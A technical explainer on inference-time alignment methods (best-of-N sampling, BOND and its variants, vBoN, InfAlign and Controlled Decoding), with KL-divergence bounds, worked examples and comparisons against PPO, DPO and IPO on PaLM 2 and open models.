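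In the three-response example, best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, with probability 0.70⁴, or 0.24. It returns C if at least one draw is C, with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or 0.19. The last row of the table shows the effect of lowering C's reward from 2 to −1. A policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against a single response from the reference model, counting a tie as half.

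| Policy | A | B | C | Win rate | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 50% | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 74% | 0.46 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.003 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 91% | 1.58 |
| Best-of-4, revised reward | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.000006 | 72% | 0.44 |

Under the revised reward, C is returned only when all four draws are C, which happens about six times in a million requests. Promoting a rare response is much harder than suppressing one. C is the best answer under the original reward, but 81% of requests produce no C among the four candidates. If the reference model gave a response a probability of one in a thousand, the developer would need about 700 draws for a 50% chance of seeing it.

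### How far best-of-N moves the model

Best-of-N's win rate against a single response from the reference model is at most N/(N + 1). The N candidates and the single response all come from that model, so if their rewards all differ, each is equally likely to have the highest. The single response therefore wins with probability 1/(N + 1). Ties can only lower best-of-N's win rate.

The drift follows from a similar argument. Let u be a response's rank, meaning the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. To win, a response must beat the other N − 1 candidates, which has a probability of u^(N−1), and any of the N draws can be the winner. If no single response is likely to come up twice, the best-of-N policy is

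π_N(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · N · u^(N−1)

The KL divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1) · log u over the selected responses. Here u is the highest of N random ranks, and its logarithm averages −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

| N | KL bound in nats | Win-rate bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Quadrupling the number of candidates quadruples the serving cost. The win rate rises by 14 percentage points when going from 4 candidates to 16, but by only 4 points when going from 16 to 64.

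*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-N drifts furthest from this model when it always returns the better response, and that drift is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and keeps growing with N.

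The formula is inexact when the same response can appear more than once among the candidates. If the most likely response has probability δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For an essay, δ is tiny and the formula is nearly exact, but for one-word answers the formula can be far off. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate based on the selected response's probability under the reference model. The old formula can overstate the drift but never understate it, so earlier plots of reward against KL may have made best-of-N look worse than it is.

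### Why best-of-N did well against reinforcement learning

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared best-of-N with PPO on models from the GPT-3 series. Measuring overoptimization with human raters would have required an enormous number of labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized a proxy's score with best-of-N and PPO, and used the gold score to check whether the responses had improved.

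With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the curves were

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the curve's formula using results up to N = 1,000, then tested it at N = 60,000, where the drift is about 10 nats.

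Best-of-N improved the gold score with far less drift, measured by KL divergence, than PPO did. The KL divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N. Each PPO update starts from the last policy, and PPO's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. But when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak. They concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods, since a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward.

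The researchers' PPO runs mostly used default settings and no KL penalty. Adding a penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL, although they warned that this could depend on the settings. The experiment is therefore better evidence that both curves rise and then fall than of how a well-tuned PPO run would compare today.

Best-of-N's efficiency also has a theoretical explanation. The tilted distribution maximizes the objective J, so no policy with the same KL divergence can earn a higher average reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N becomes equivalent to the tilted distribution as responses get longer, under strong assumptions about how the text is generated. In simulations with more than 1,000 possible responses, the divergence between the two stayed below 0.01 for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible responses, it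 stayed below 0.5. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the equivalence extends to text from a Markov chain, in which each token depends on the ones just before it.

The three-response example falls in the less favourable range. A tilted distribution with the same drift as best-of-4 has a β of 0.76 and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. Its average reward is 0.99, compared with 0.95 for best-of-4. If best-of-N is usually this close to the optimum, PPO's extra drift in the 2022 experiments probably means that PPO fell short of its target.

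Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and applied both best-of-N and exponential tilting. With either method, the highest gold score they could reach grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The square root of log M rises by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000.

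Their theory also indicates how strongly to steer. The KL budget should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Best-of-N's drift grows with log N, so the useful number of candidates rises roughly in proportion to M. Beyond that point, extra candidates mainly raise the chance of picking a response that the proxy scores too highly.

### BOND and its log-rank reward

A developer who has settled on a reward may want the quality of best-of-N without generating N responses every time. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) introduced best-of-N distillation (BOND), which trains a model so that a single response follows the best-of-N distribution. The factor u^(N−1) equals exp[(N − 1) · log u], so best-of-N is a tilted distribution. Its reward is log u, where u is a response's rank, and its β is 1/(N − 1), or 1/3 for best-of-4. Sessa and colleagues also derive a correction for responses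 that come up more than once.

This reward puts more weight on avoiding bad responses than on finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises log u by 0.69, as much as moving from the median to the top. The reward also ignores the scale of the original scores. If the reward model gave C a score of 200 instead of 2, best-of-N would behave the same way, whereas the ordinary tilted distribution would put almost all its probability on C. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these properties make the log-rank reward harder to exploit.

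BOND's loss combines the two directions of KL divergence into the Jeffreys divergence. The model reduces KL(π_N ‖ π), the spreading direction that DPO follows, by learning to reproduce responses that best-of-N has selected. It reduces KL(π ‖ π_N), the concentrating direction, by generating its own responses and receiving the log-rank reward for them. PPO follows this direction too and trains in much the same way.

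Sessa and colleagues tested the combination on the XSum summarization dataset with a T5 language model and N = 8. During training, they estimated each summary's rank from 16 reference samples. Weighting the two directions equally reduced both divergences. It also raised the ranks of the model's summaries about as much as training on the second direction alone, while training on the first alone lagged behind.

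Distilling a large N in one step takes a lot of computation because the training loop has to generate N candidates for each example. BOND can repeat a smaller step instead. Best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 policy is best-of-4 of the original, so ten perfect rounds would amount to best-of-1,024. After each round, the latest policy becomes the anchor, the model that generates the next round's candidates. On XSum, the reward levelled off in runs with a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16, but kept rising in the iterative version, with about the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Training still has to stop before the effective N becomes large enough to cause overoptimization.

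A practical version, J-BOND, uses only three responses per prompt, one from the policy and two from the anchor. The policy's response is penalized by log 16 only if it scores worse than both anchor responses. A response of median quality scores worse than both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, which matches the log-rank reward at the median. The anchor's weights follow a moving average of the policy's weights. In a test on Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, this moving average produced the same reward as updating the anchor periodically, with much less drift.

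Sessa and colleagues then compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, on conversational prompts. J-BOND achieved a better balance of reward and KL than REINFORCE did at any of the four β values they tried (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1), and it didn't require choosing β in advance. The rewards in this comparison came from the reward model used in training, so they don't show whether people preferred the responses.

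Google used J-BOND for the released Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1 models. Gemma 1.1 7B beat Mistral 7B v0.2 on safety and instruction following, but the two models differ in much more than their alignment method.

BOND saves computation at serving time but requires a lot of it in training. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) say that iterative BOND takes a prohibitive amount of computation because every round needs fresh samples. They prove that repeated best-of-N converges to an equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete on the logarithm of their win rates. Their own method, which needs less computation, solves a similar game without the logarithm and matched or beat J-BOND in their experiments.

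### How much of best-of-N the imitation recovers

Variational best-of-N (vBoN), which Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, uses only the second of BOND's two directions. The researchers maximize a quantity that is never less than

(N − 1) · E[log u] − KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

and they use PPO to do it. N is just a number in this formula, so training for best-of-100 costs no more than training for best-of-10. The extra work lies in estimating u, which requires sampling from the reference model and scoring the samples before training starts. With 250 samples per prompt, the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from those with 600. Even 32 samples, which took ten minutes on one GPU, produced a competitive model.

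In their first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. They varied each method's steering strength and looked for settings on the Pareto front, where no other trained model did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The table gives each method's share of the front. BoNBoN also tries to imitate best-of-N, by learning from the best and worst of N responses.

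| Method | Win rate against KL | Average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-N sampling itself did better than all four. Fine-tuning on the responses that best-of-N selected did not balance reward and KL well.

The second experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with N = 100 for vBoN and β = 0.05 for PPO. A larger reward model, not used in training, scored the summaries. Best-of-100 again scored highest. vBoN scored clearly higher than PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, where the model mostly picks its most likely tokens, but the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1. DPO and BoNBoN scored far lower than the other methods at the higher temperatures. For one post printed in full in the paper, the starting model's summary scored 3.1, PPO's 4.6, vBoN's 6.8 and best-of-100's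 9.2. One post is weak evidence, but the order matches the average scores at low temperature.

The distilled model generates one response per request, so it avoids best-of-N's loss of throughput. But its weights are again specific to one reward, and also to one N. A change that preserves the ranking of responses, such as doubling every score, requires no retraining. New reward weights or a penalty for invented facts change the ranking, so the developer has to retrain the model. With vBoN, the developer can rescore and reuse the stored reference samples but has to repeat the PPO run. J-BOND's samples came from an anchor that changed throughout training, so a new run needs new samples.

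### Training a model for selection

The opposite approach keeps best-of-N at serving time and trains the model to generate a better set of candidates. Ordinary training improves the average response, but best-of-N uses only the highest-scoring one. A model whose answers vary and are occasionally excellent therefore works better with best-of-N than one that gives 64 similar, fairly good answers.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, show the difference on mathematics problems. They weight each training example by how much a better chance of solving it would improve the final result. If 64 attempts will follow, a problem the model already solves half the time gets almost no weight, while one it solves once in a hundred attempts keeps 72% of its usual weight. With an older seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, this raised the share of problems with at least one correct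 answer in 64 attempts from 59.8% to 67.6%, but lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 15.8% to 13.5%. The standard errors are about two points for the 64-attempt figures and 1.5 for the single-attempt figures, so the gain is more certain than the loss.

The first result depends on a checker that always recognizes a correct answer. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) covers selection by a learned verifier. On a similar test with Gemma 2B, fine-tuning on the best of 16 samples improved the accuracy of later best-of-N selection, but including best-of-N in the training loop improved it more.

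Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to learned rewards in *InfAlign*. They prove that for any inference-time procedure, there is a transformed reward for which ordinary KL-penalized training gives the best win rate after the procedure has run. Their practical method estimates each response's rank u from 100 reference samples, replaces the reward with a function of u, and runs PPO. For best-of-4, exp(10u) worked well. About 63% of that function's range lies in the top tenth of responses, so excellent responses get much higher rewards than good ones, while bad and mediocre responses get nearly the same reward. BOND's log u varies most among the worst responses, which makes sense for a model that will give only one response.

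They tested this on PaLM 2, an earlier Google model, by comparing best-of-4 responses from the trained and untrained models. The win rate was up to 3% higher than with the best competing method on a helpfulness dataset and up to 8% higher on Reddit summaries, where the competing methods included PPO, IPO and BOND. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses and agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, roughly as often as human raters agree with each other. The method also outperformed the others at N = 2 and N = 32, so the training did not depend on one exact value of N.

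InfAlign still builds a particular reward into the weights. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) train one model to work with several rewards, so that the choice between them can wait until serving time. In their example, a response is a number y between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and another's is 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. Training on the average of the two produces a model that always answers 0.5, giving each user a reward of 0.75. If best-of-2 sampling will be used at serving time, the optimal model instead spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1. Selecting the better of two answers with either user's reward then gives that user 0.83 on average, compared with 0.67 for a single answer.

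This approach, called meta-alignment, needs only a small change to GRPO. It replaces each response's reward with an estimate of how much the best-of-N result would improve if that response became more likely. In a test with Mistral 7B, one reward favoured responses of length 50 and the other favoured length 150. Standard GRPO produced mostly medium-length responses, while meta-alignment produced both short and long ones for best-of-N to choose from.

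Takakura and colleagues also trained Alpaca 7B on rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, with larger reward models as judges. When best-of-4 sampling selected the responses, the meta-aligned models achieved better trade-offs between the two qualities than models trained on a weighted sum of the rewards. Without selection, they did not outperform those models, because weighted-sum training directly optimizes the single response each user receives.

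## Controlled Decoding compared with PPO, DPO and IPO on PaLM 2

Best-of-N applies the reward only to finished responses, so it uses as much computation on a response that went wrong in its first sentence as on a good one. Mudgal and colleagues introduced Controlled Decoding, which applies a prediction of the reward during generation. They compared it with PPO, DPO and IPO on Google's small PaLM 2 models. These experiments are the original evidence for their claim that controllers are easier to reconfigure than trained models.

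### FUDGE and the prefix scorer

Controlled Decoding builds on an earlier controller called FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, set out to make a frozen language model write text with a chosen attribute, such as formality. They trained a small classifier to read the beginning of a text and predict whether the complete text would have the attribute. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the next token:

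P(token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(token | text so far) · P(attribute | text so far, token)

The frozen model supplies the first factor and the classifier the second. Suppose the model gives "want" a probability of 0.6 and "prefer" 0.1, and the classifier gives the text a 20% chance of turning out formal after "want" and a 90% chance after "prefer". The products are 0.12 and 0.09, so "prefer" goes from one-sixth as likely as "want" to three-quarters as likely. To save time, FUDGE considers only the 200 tokens that the frozen model rates most likely.

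In one test, the model had to complete 154 of Shakespeare's couplets with a ten-syllable line that kept the meter, rhymed and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained a separate classifier for each requirement and summed their log-probabilities. GPT-2 Medium never succeeded on its own. A fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time and FUDGE 44%, and both lost the same amount of grammatical quality. The forecast lets the controller choose words that suit a requirement several words ahead. When one line had to rhyme with "fear", FUDGE inserted "pretty" before "clear" so that the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable.

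Controlled Decoding replaces the yes-or-no attribute with a numerical reward. Its prefix scorer, V, estimates the average reward of the complete response if the frozen model writes the rest without any steering:

V(x, y₁…y_t) = E[r(x,y)], with the remaining tokens drawn from π_ref

In the three-response example, B and C share a first token. After that token, the reference model continues to B (reward 1) five times as often as to C (reward 2), so the token's value is 1.17.

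### Two targets for training the scorer

The true average reward after a prefix is unknown, so the scorer must learn it from something observable. Mudgal and colleagues tried two training targets, CD-FUDGE and CD-Q.

CD-FUDGE trains on the observed final reward. The frozen model generates complete responses, the reward model scores each one, and that score becomes the target for every prefix of the response, so a 100-token response supplies 100 training examples. The targets are noisy. For example, the prefix shared by B and C is sometimes labelled 1 and sometimes 2, but minimizing the squared error over many responses brings the prediction to the average, 1.17. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity assumptions, this procedure converges to the same solution as training on the true averages, provided the frozen model generated the responses.

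CD-Q uses a Bellman target, which relies on the fact that the value of a prefix equals the average value of its possible extensions by one token:

target = Σ_z π_ref(z | x, y₁…y_t) · V(x, y₁…y_t, z)

For a finished response, the target is the actual reward, so training passes information backwards from the ends of responses to their beginnings. If the scorer currently predicts 0.9 for B and 2.2 for C, the target for their shared first token is 5/6 of 0.9 plus 1/6 of 2.2, or 1.12. The target becomes more accurate as those predictions do. CD-Q can learn from stored responses that another model wrote, but it needs the frozen model's next-token probabilities throughout training. Its targets average over the whole vocabulary instead of relying on one random continuation, which reduces noise, but they also contain the scorer's errors.

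A new reward requires a new scorer, whichever target is used. The developer can rescore the stored responses and doesn't have to retrain the language model.

### Reweighting tokens or selecting blocks

Once trained, the scorer can steer the frozen model token by token. The controller multiplies each token's probability by an exponential of its predicted reward:

π(z | x, y₁…y_t) ∝ π_ref(z | x, y₁…y_t) · exp[V(x, y₁…y_t, z)/β]

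One call to the scorer at each position gives values for all possible next tokens. Neither training target contains β, so a developer can change the steering strength from one request to the next.

The alternative is blockwise selection, in which the frozen model writes N continuations of M tokens each, the controller keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and the process repeats from there. This generates about as many tokens as best-of-N with the same N, so throughput is similar, but the first words appear much sooner. With 32-token blocks, a user who asks for a 512-token essay sees the beginning after 32 tokens instead of 512.

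Each selection is a small best-of-N step, so the earlier KL bound applies to every block. Beirami and colleagues prove that the drift of the whole response is at most log N − (N − 1)/N times the expected number of blocks, however the developer obtained the scorer. For N = 6, blocks of 32 tokens and a response of 128 tokens, the calculation is

log 6 − 5/6 = 1.79 − 0.83 = 0.96 nats per block

0.96 · 128/32 = 3.8 nats for the response

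Best-of-N would need about 125 complete responses, or 16,000 tokens instead of 768, to reach the same bound. Repeated selection can therefore move the policy a long way with relatively few generated tokens, but the scorer determines whether the responses get better.

### Why token-by-token control misses the sequence-level optimum

Mudgal and colleagues prove that their token rule is optimal for an objective that weighs V against the KL divergence at each next token. They note that this objective is more restrictive than the sequence-level one behind PPO and DPO. The token rule uses the exponential of the expected reward, while the tilted distribution, which solves the sequence-level objective, uses the expected exponential of the reward.

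Suppose β is 1 and the frozen model is equally likely to choose a safe token, which always leads to a reward of 1, or a risky token, which leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both have an expected reward of 1, so Controlled Decoding multiplies both probabilities by exp(1), or 2.72, and they remain at 50% after normalization. The tilted distribution multiplies the safe token's probability by 2.72 and the risky token's by the average of exp(0) and exp(2), which is 4.19, so the risky token's probability rises to 61%.

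The risky token should get the higher weight because the controller will still be steering after it. V is calculated as if the frozen model finished the response alone, reaching the reward of 2 half the time. With steering at the next step, the response reaches it 88% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the forecast that accounts for this later steering, β · log E[exp(value/β)], averaging over the frozen model's next tokens. For the risky token, it equals 1.43 instead of 1. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) derives the same kind of correction as an expectation over future exponentiated rewards.

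With β = 1, the mistake lowers the objective only slightly in this example, from the optimal 1.24 to 1.22 for Controlled Decoding. Stronger steering widens the gap. With β = 0.25, the optimal policy picks the risky token 96% of the time and has an average reward of 1.96, while Controlled Decoding still picks it half the time and has an average reward of 1.50.

In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) constructed a more damaging case. One token always leads to a reward of 0.1, and the other leads to a reward of 1 5% of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.05. As β approaches zero, Controlled Decoding always takes the certain 0.1, while the optimal policy always reaches the reward of 1. Controlled Decoding can also drift further from the frozen model than the optimal policy does while earning less. If the frozen model chooses the certain token only 1% of the time, always choosing it gives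 a divergence of 4.6 nats, compared with 3.0 nats for always reaching the reward of 1.

The token rule can also steer too hard. For example, a mathematics problem might give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with β set to 0.1. If one token always leads to a correct answer and another does so half the time, the expected exponential for the first is about twice that for the second, but Controlled Decoding favours the first by a factor of exp(10)/exp(5), or about 148. FUDGE's original rule avoids this problem for a yes-or-no attribute because it multiplies each token's probability by the probability of success.

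Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯, learns the distribution of final rewards. The controller can use this distribution to compute the expected exponential for any β. Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯ with token-by-token Controlled Decoding on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Drift is measured in nats.

| Test and frozen model | Frozen model alone | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | Drift, Controlled Decoding | Drift, Q♯ |
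|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Controlled Decoding and Q♯ differ little in accuracy, but Controlled Decoding drifts two to three times as far from the unsteered model. Part of the gap comes from the training data rather than the formula. Q♯ collects new data while it steers the model, so its scorer is trained on the kind of prefix it will score in use, whereas the Controlled Decoding scorer is trained only on text from the unsteered model.

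### How Mudgal and colleagues set up the comparison

Most of the experiments used PaLM 2-XXS as the frozen model, and the prefix scorer started from the same model. DPO and IPO normally learn from stored pairs of responses, but Mudgal and colleagues used online versions, which are stronger competitors because they learn from pairs sampled from the current policy and ranked by reward. SLiC appears in the paper's classification of methods but not in its experiments.

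The researchers varied the steering strength of every method and plotted reward against KL divergence, because a single setting would not give a fair comparison. Varying the strength of PPO, DPO and IPO required several training runs for each. For token-by-token control they only had to change β, and for the selection methods, N. They focused on divergences below 10 nats because policies above that showed clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

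The KL measurements put blockwise control at a disadvantage. Its KL values, like those for best-of-N, are upper bounds, so the true curves for both methods are at least as good as the published ones. The evaluation also used sequence-level KL divergence, which PPO, DPO and IPO optimize directly and Controlled Decoding does not.

### Length, helpfulness and summaries

The first experiment rewarded long replies in Reddit conversations. The reward was the natural logarithm of the ratio of the reply's length to 1,024 tokens, so doubling the length added 0.69. Blockwise CD-Q and best-of-N achieved the best trade-off between length and KL. With N = 6, blockwise CD-Q produced about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. This is consistent with the KL bounds, which are about 2.9 nats for both three blocks at N = 6 and one best-of-50 selection.

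Token-by-token control with either scorer also did better than PPO, DPO and IPO on length. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse than blockwise CD-Q. The researchers suspect this is because CD-FUDGE's scores are noisier. When they used both scorers to predict the lengths of complete replies, the CD-FUDGE predictions were far noisier. Noise is especially harmful in blockwise selection because the controller always picks the highest score, even when that score is high by mistake.

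Length is a convenient reward for a first test because it has no labelling noise and a higher score always means a better result, but it is also unusually easy to satisfy. The second experiment tested helpfulness and harmlessness, which are closer to what developers want, and the methods ranked differently. The reward came from a model trained on human preferences between chatbot replies, and the much larger PaLM 2-L judged how often each method's replies beat those of the frozen model.

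Token-by-token control offered little improvement over the trained models. Both blockwise versions improved the win rate substantially and did far better than PPO and IPO at the same KL divergence, but neither matched best-of-N.

The scorer's accuracy helps explain the shortfall. Mudgal and colleagues tested the scorers and the reward model on pairs of complete replies with known human preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the preferred reply higher. Guessing would give 50%.

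| Scorer | Test pairs | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CD-Q | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| CD-FUDGE | 62.9% | 63.2% |
| Reward model | 70.9% | 80.4% |

On test pairs of complete replies, the reward model was 21 points more accurate than guessing, while the prefix scorers were only 13 points more accurate. Judging unfinished replies is presumably harder. Best-of-N uses the reward model itself, so it doesn't lose this accuracy. The researchers attribute the prefix scorers' low accuracy to noisy training data and suggest that better methods of learning the value function could improve it.

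The third experiment used the same judge for summaries of Reddit posts and compared only blockwise CD-Q, IPO and best-of-N. Blockwise CD-Q beat IPO, and best-of-N beat both. Across the two preference tasks, blockwise control had a clear advantage over the trained models at equal KL, but the evidence for token-by-token control comes mainly from the length experiment.

### Changing the reward weights or the base model

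The main advantage claimed for Controlled Decoding was configurability, which two experiments tested. In one of them, the fourth experiment, the researchers used blockwise CD-FUDGE to combine separate scorers for helpfulness and length. Selecting for helpfulness and harmlessness alone made replies longer. Giving the length scorer a negative weight returned replies to their original length but lowered the helpfulness win rate, so part of the earlier gain had evidently come with extra length.

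The new reward weights required no training. Mudgal and colleagues point out that PPO, DPO and IPO would have needed a new run for each combination. Later training methods did produce models with adjustable reward weights. Controlled Decoding uses expected reward, which makes it miss the sequence-level optimum but also makes rewards easy to combine. The expected value of w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ is exactly w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, so two accurate scorers give an accurate forecast for any weights. The logarithm of an expected exponential does not add up in this way, so a controller designed to sample from the tilted distribution cannot simply combine two separately trained forecasts.

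The fifth experiment replaced the frozen model, PaLM 2-XXS, without retraining the CD-Q scorer. The new model was PaLM 2-S for length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases, CD-Q performed about as well as best-of-N on the new model. For helpfulness, this was better than on PaLM 2-XXS, where best-of-N had stayed ahead. The paper gives no reason for the difference.

In principle, a scorer is specific to the frozen model whose continuations it was trained on. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that each new base model needs new responses and a retrained scorer. The PaLM 2 experiment shows that this isn't always necessary within one model family. Blockwise selection also tolerates some scoring errors because it uses only the ranking of the candidates. For example, underestimating every block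 by the same amount doesn't change which one is selected.

### Block size, DPO and equal throughput

The block size determines how early the controller intervenes. In the sixth experiment, smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between helpfulness and KL. With N = 6 and a 128-token response, cutting the blocks from 32 tokens to 8 raises the KL bound from 3.8 nats to 15.3, and the scorer must score each choice from less text. The researchers did not try blocks longer than 32 tokens, because blockwise control would then lose its efficiency advantage over best-of-N. When the block is as long as the response, the method is best-of-N with a different scorer.

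Training and steering can also be combined. In the seventh experiment, the researchers applied the same CD-Q scorer to a model that DPO had already trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. At a total divergence of about 5 nats, the combination needed N = 8 candidates to match blockwise CD-Q with N = 32 on the original model, so serving it takes roughly a quarter of the computation. In a further comparison of four DPO checkpoints, as few as four candidates reached a win rate of about 0.70, which took 32 without DPO.

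The computational saving is more certain than the KL comparison. The researchers estimated the combined drift by adding the DPO model's divergence to the bound for the blockwise step, each about 2.5 nats, but divergences do not generally add. In the three-response example, tilting by the reward with β = 1 moves the policy 0.25 nats from the reference model, and a second identical tilt moves it 0.28 nats from that new position. The final policy is 1.11 nats from the reference model, about twice the sum. DPO and the scorer are aimed at the same goal, so the true drift of the combination could exceed 5 nats, although the blockwise bound is loose, which would make the drift smaller.

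Combining DPO with Controlled Decoding is useful when one part of the reward is stable and another changes. DPO can train the stable part into the weights, so less adjustment is needed from the controller at serving time. But that part stays tied to its original reward, which makes the system somewhat less configurable.

In all of these comparisons, blockwise control uses more computation than a trained model, which generates only one response. The eighth experiment corrected for this by letting the DPO model use best-of-N with the same N. For the length reward, blockwise CD-Q on the original model outperformed DPO with best-of-N at N = 4, 8 and 16, and its lead grew with N. The researchers varied the block size to get different KL values for each N.

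Mudgal and colleagues didn't repeat this exact comparison for helpfulness and harmlessness. Instead, they applied blockwise CD-Q and best-of-N to the DPO model with N = 4, and the two methods performed equally well. Only the length experiment therefore supports the claim that steering a frozen model beats training it with DPO at equal throughput. That experiment measured throughput by the number of parallel candidates, without timing requests. Mudgal and colleagues left a fuller study of throughput and latency to later work.

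### Later tests on open models

PaLM 2-XXS was a small model even in 2024, but its results for blockwise selection largely carry over to other models. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) tested the method on eight open models with about seven or eight billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They scored unfinished text with ready-made reward models and gave blockwise selection the same total computation as best-of-30.

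Another experiment varied the number of candidates from block to block. With a budget of twelve candidate blocks in total, for example, a uniform schedule generates 3, 3, 3 and 3 candidates, while a decaying schedule generates 6, 3, 2 and 1. The decaying schedule did best and a growing one did worst, which suggests that the opening of a response largely determines how good the rest can be. For example, a reply that begins by explaining how to hack a computer is hard to make harmless later.

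With the decaying schedule, blockwise selection beat best-of-30 in 31 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. On helpfulness and harmlessness, its average win rate against the frozen model was 77%, compared with 70% for best-of-30, as judged by GPT-4.1. One of the eight models had already gone through DPO training, and for that model the win rates were 73% and 62%. Best-of-N stayed ahead on the same kind of task with PaLM 2, but the PaLM 2 curves compared the methods at equal KL divergence, whereas Quamar and colleagues compared them at equal computation. Blockwise selection can move the policy further for the same computation, so it will often win at equal computation even if it gains less per nat of KL divergence.

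Token-by-token control has done less well. Rashid and colleagues compared the CD-FUDGE version with DPO, PPO and best-of-10, but tested PPO only on summaries. The table gives average rewards over 100 responses, as scored by a reward model that did not guide the generation.

| Task and model | Frozen model alone | Controlled Decoding | DPO | PPO | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 2.41 | 2.20 |
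| Helpful and harmless dialogue, Llama 2 7B | −1.42 | −1.08 | −0.79 | – | 0.17 |
| General instructions, Zephyr 7B | −0.18 | −0.04 | −0.57 | – | 1.15 |

Controlled Decoding improved on the frozen model every time, but the gains were close to the standard errors, which were as high as 0.33. Best-of-10 was far better on all three tasks. Rashid and colleagues had more success with a scorer that learns directly from preferences. They truncated preferred and rejected responses and trained the scorer to rate the beginning of the preferred one higher. With this scorer, the average reward on the summaries was 2.36, close to PPO's.

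Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. They applied token-by-token Controlled Decoding to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and the average reward rose from 2.76 to 3.09 on one set of prompts and from 2.95 to 3.10 on another. The method brought no improvement on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Changing the rewards used to train the scorer raised the Qwen results further, to 3.23 and 3.37. For each prompt, the researchers estimated a threshold from ten sample responses, then compressed the rewards into a fixed range so that most of the difference lay near that threshold. This adds nothing to the serving cost because it happens before the scorer is trained.

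Token-by-token control has a clearer advantage when the frozen model makes one identifiable mistake. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a puzzle in which several paths leave a central point. The model must write out the path that leads to a given goal. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model to pick the first step at random and then follow that path, so with five paths it succeeds one time in five. REINFORCE and a variant of DPO did no better, and DPO's success rate fell to zero because it lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected paths. Controlled Decoding solved nearly every puzzle. The frozen model already gave the correct first step a reasonable probability and could follow any path once it had started, so the scorer only had to correct one choice.

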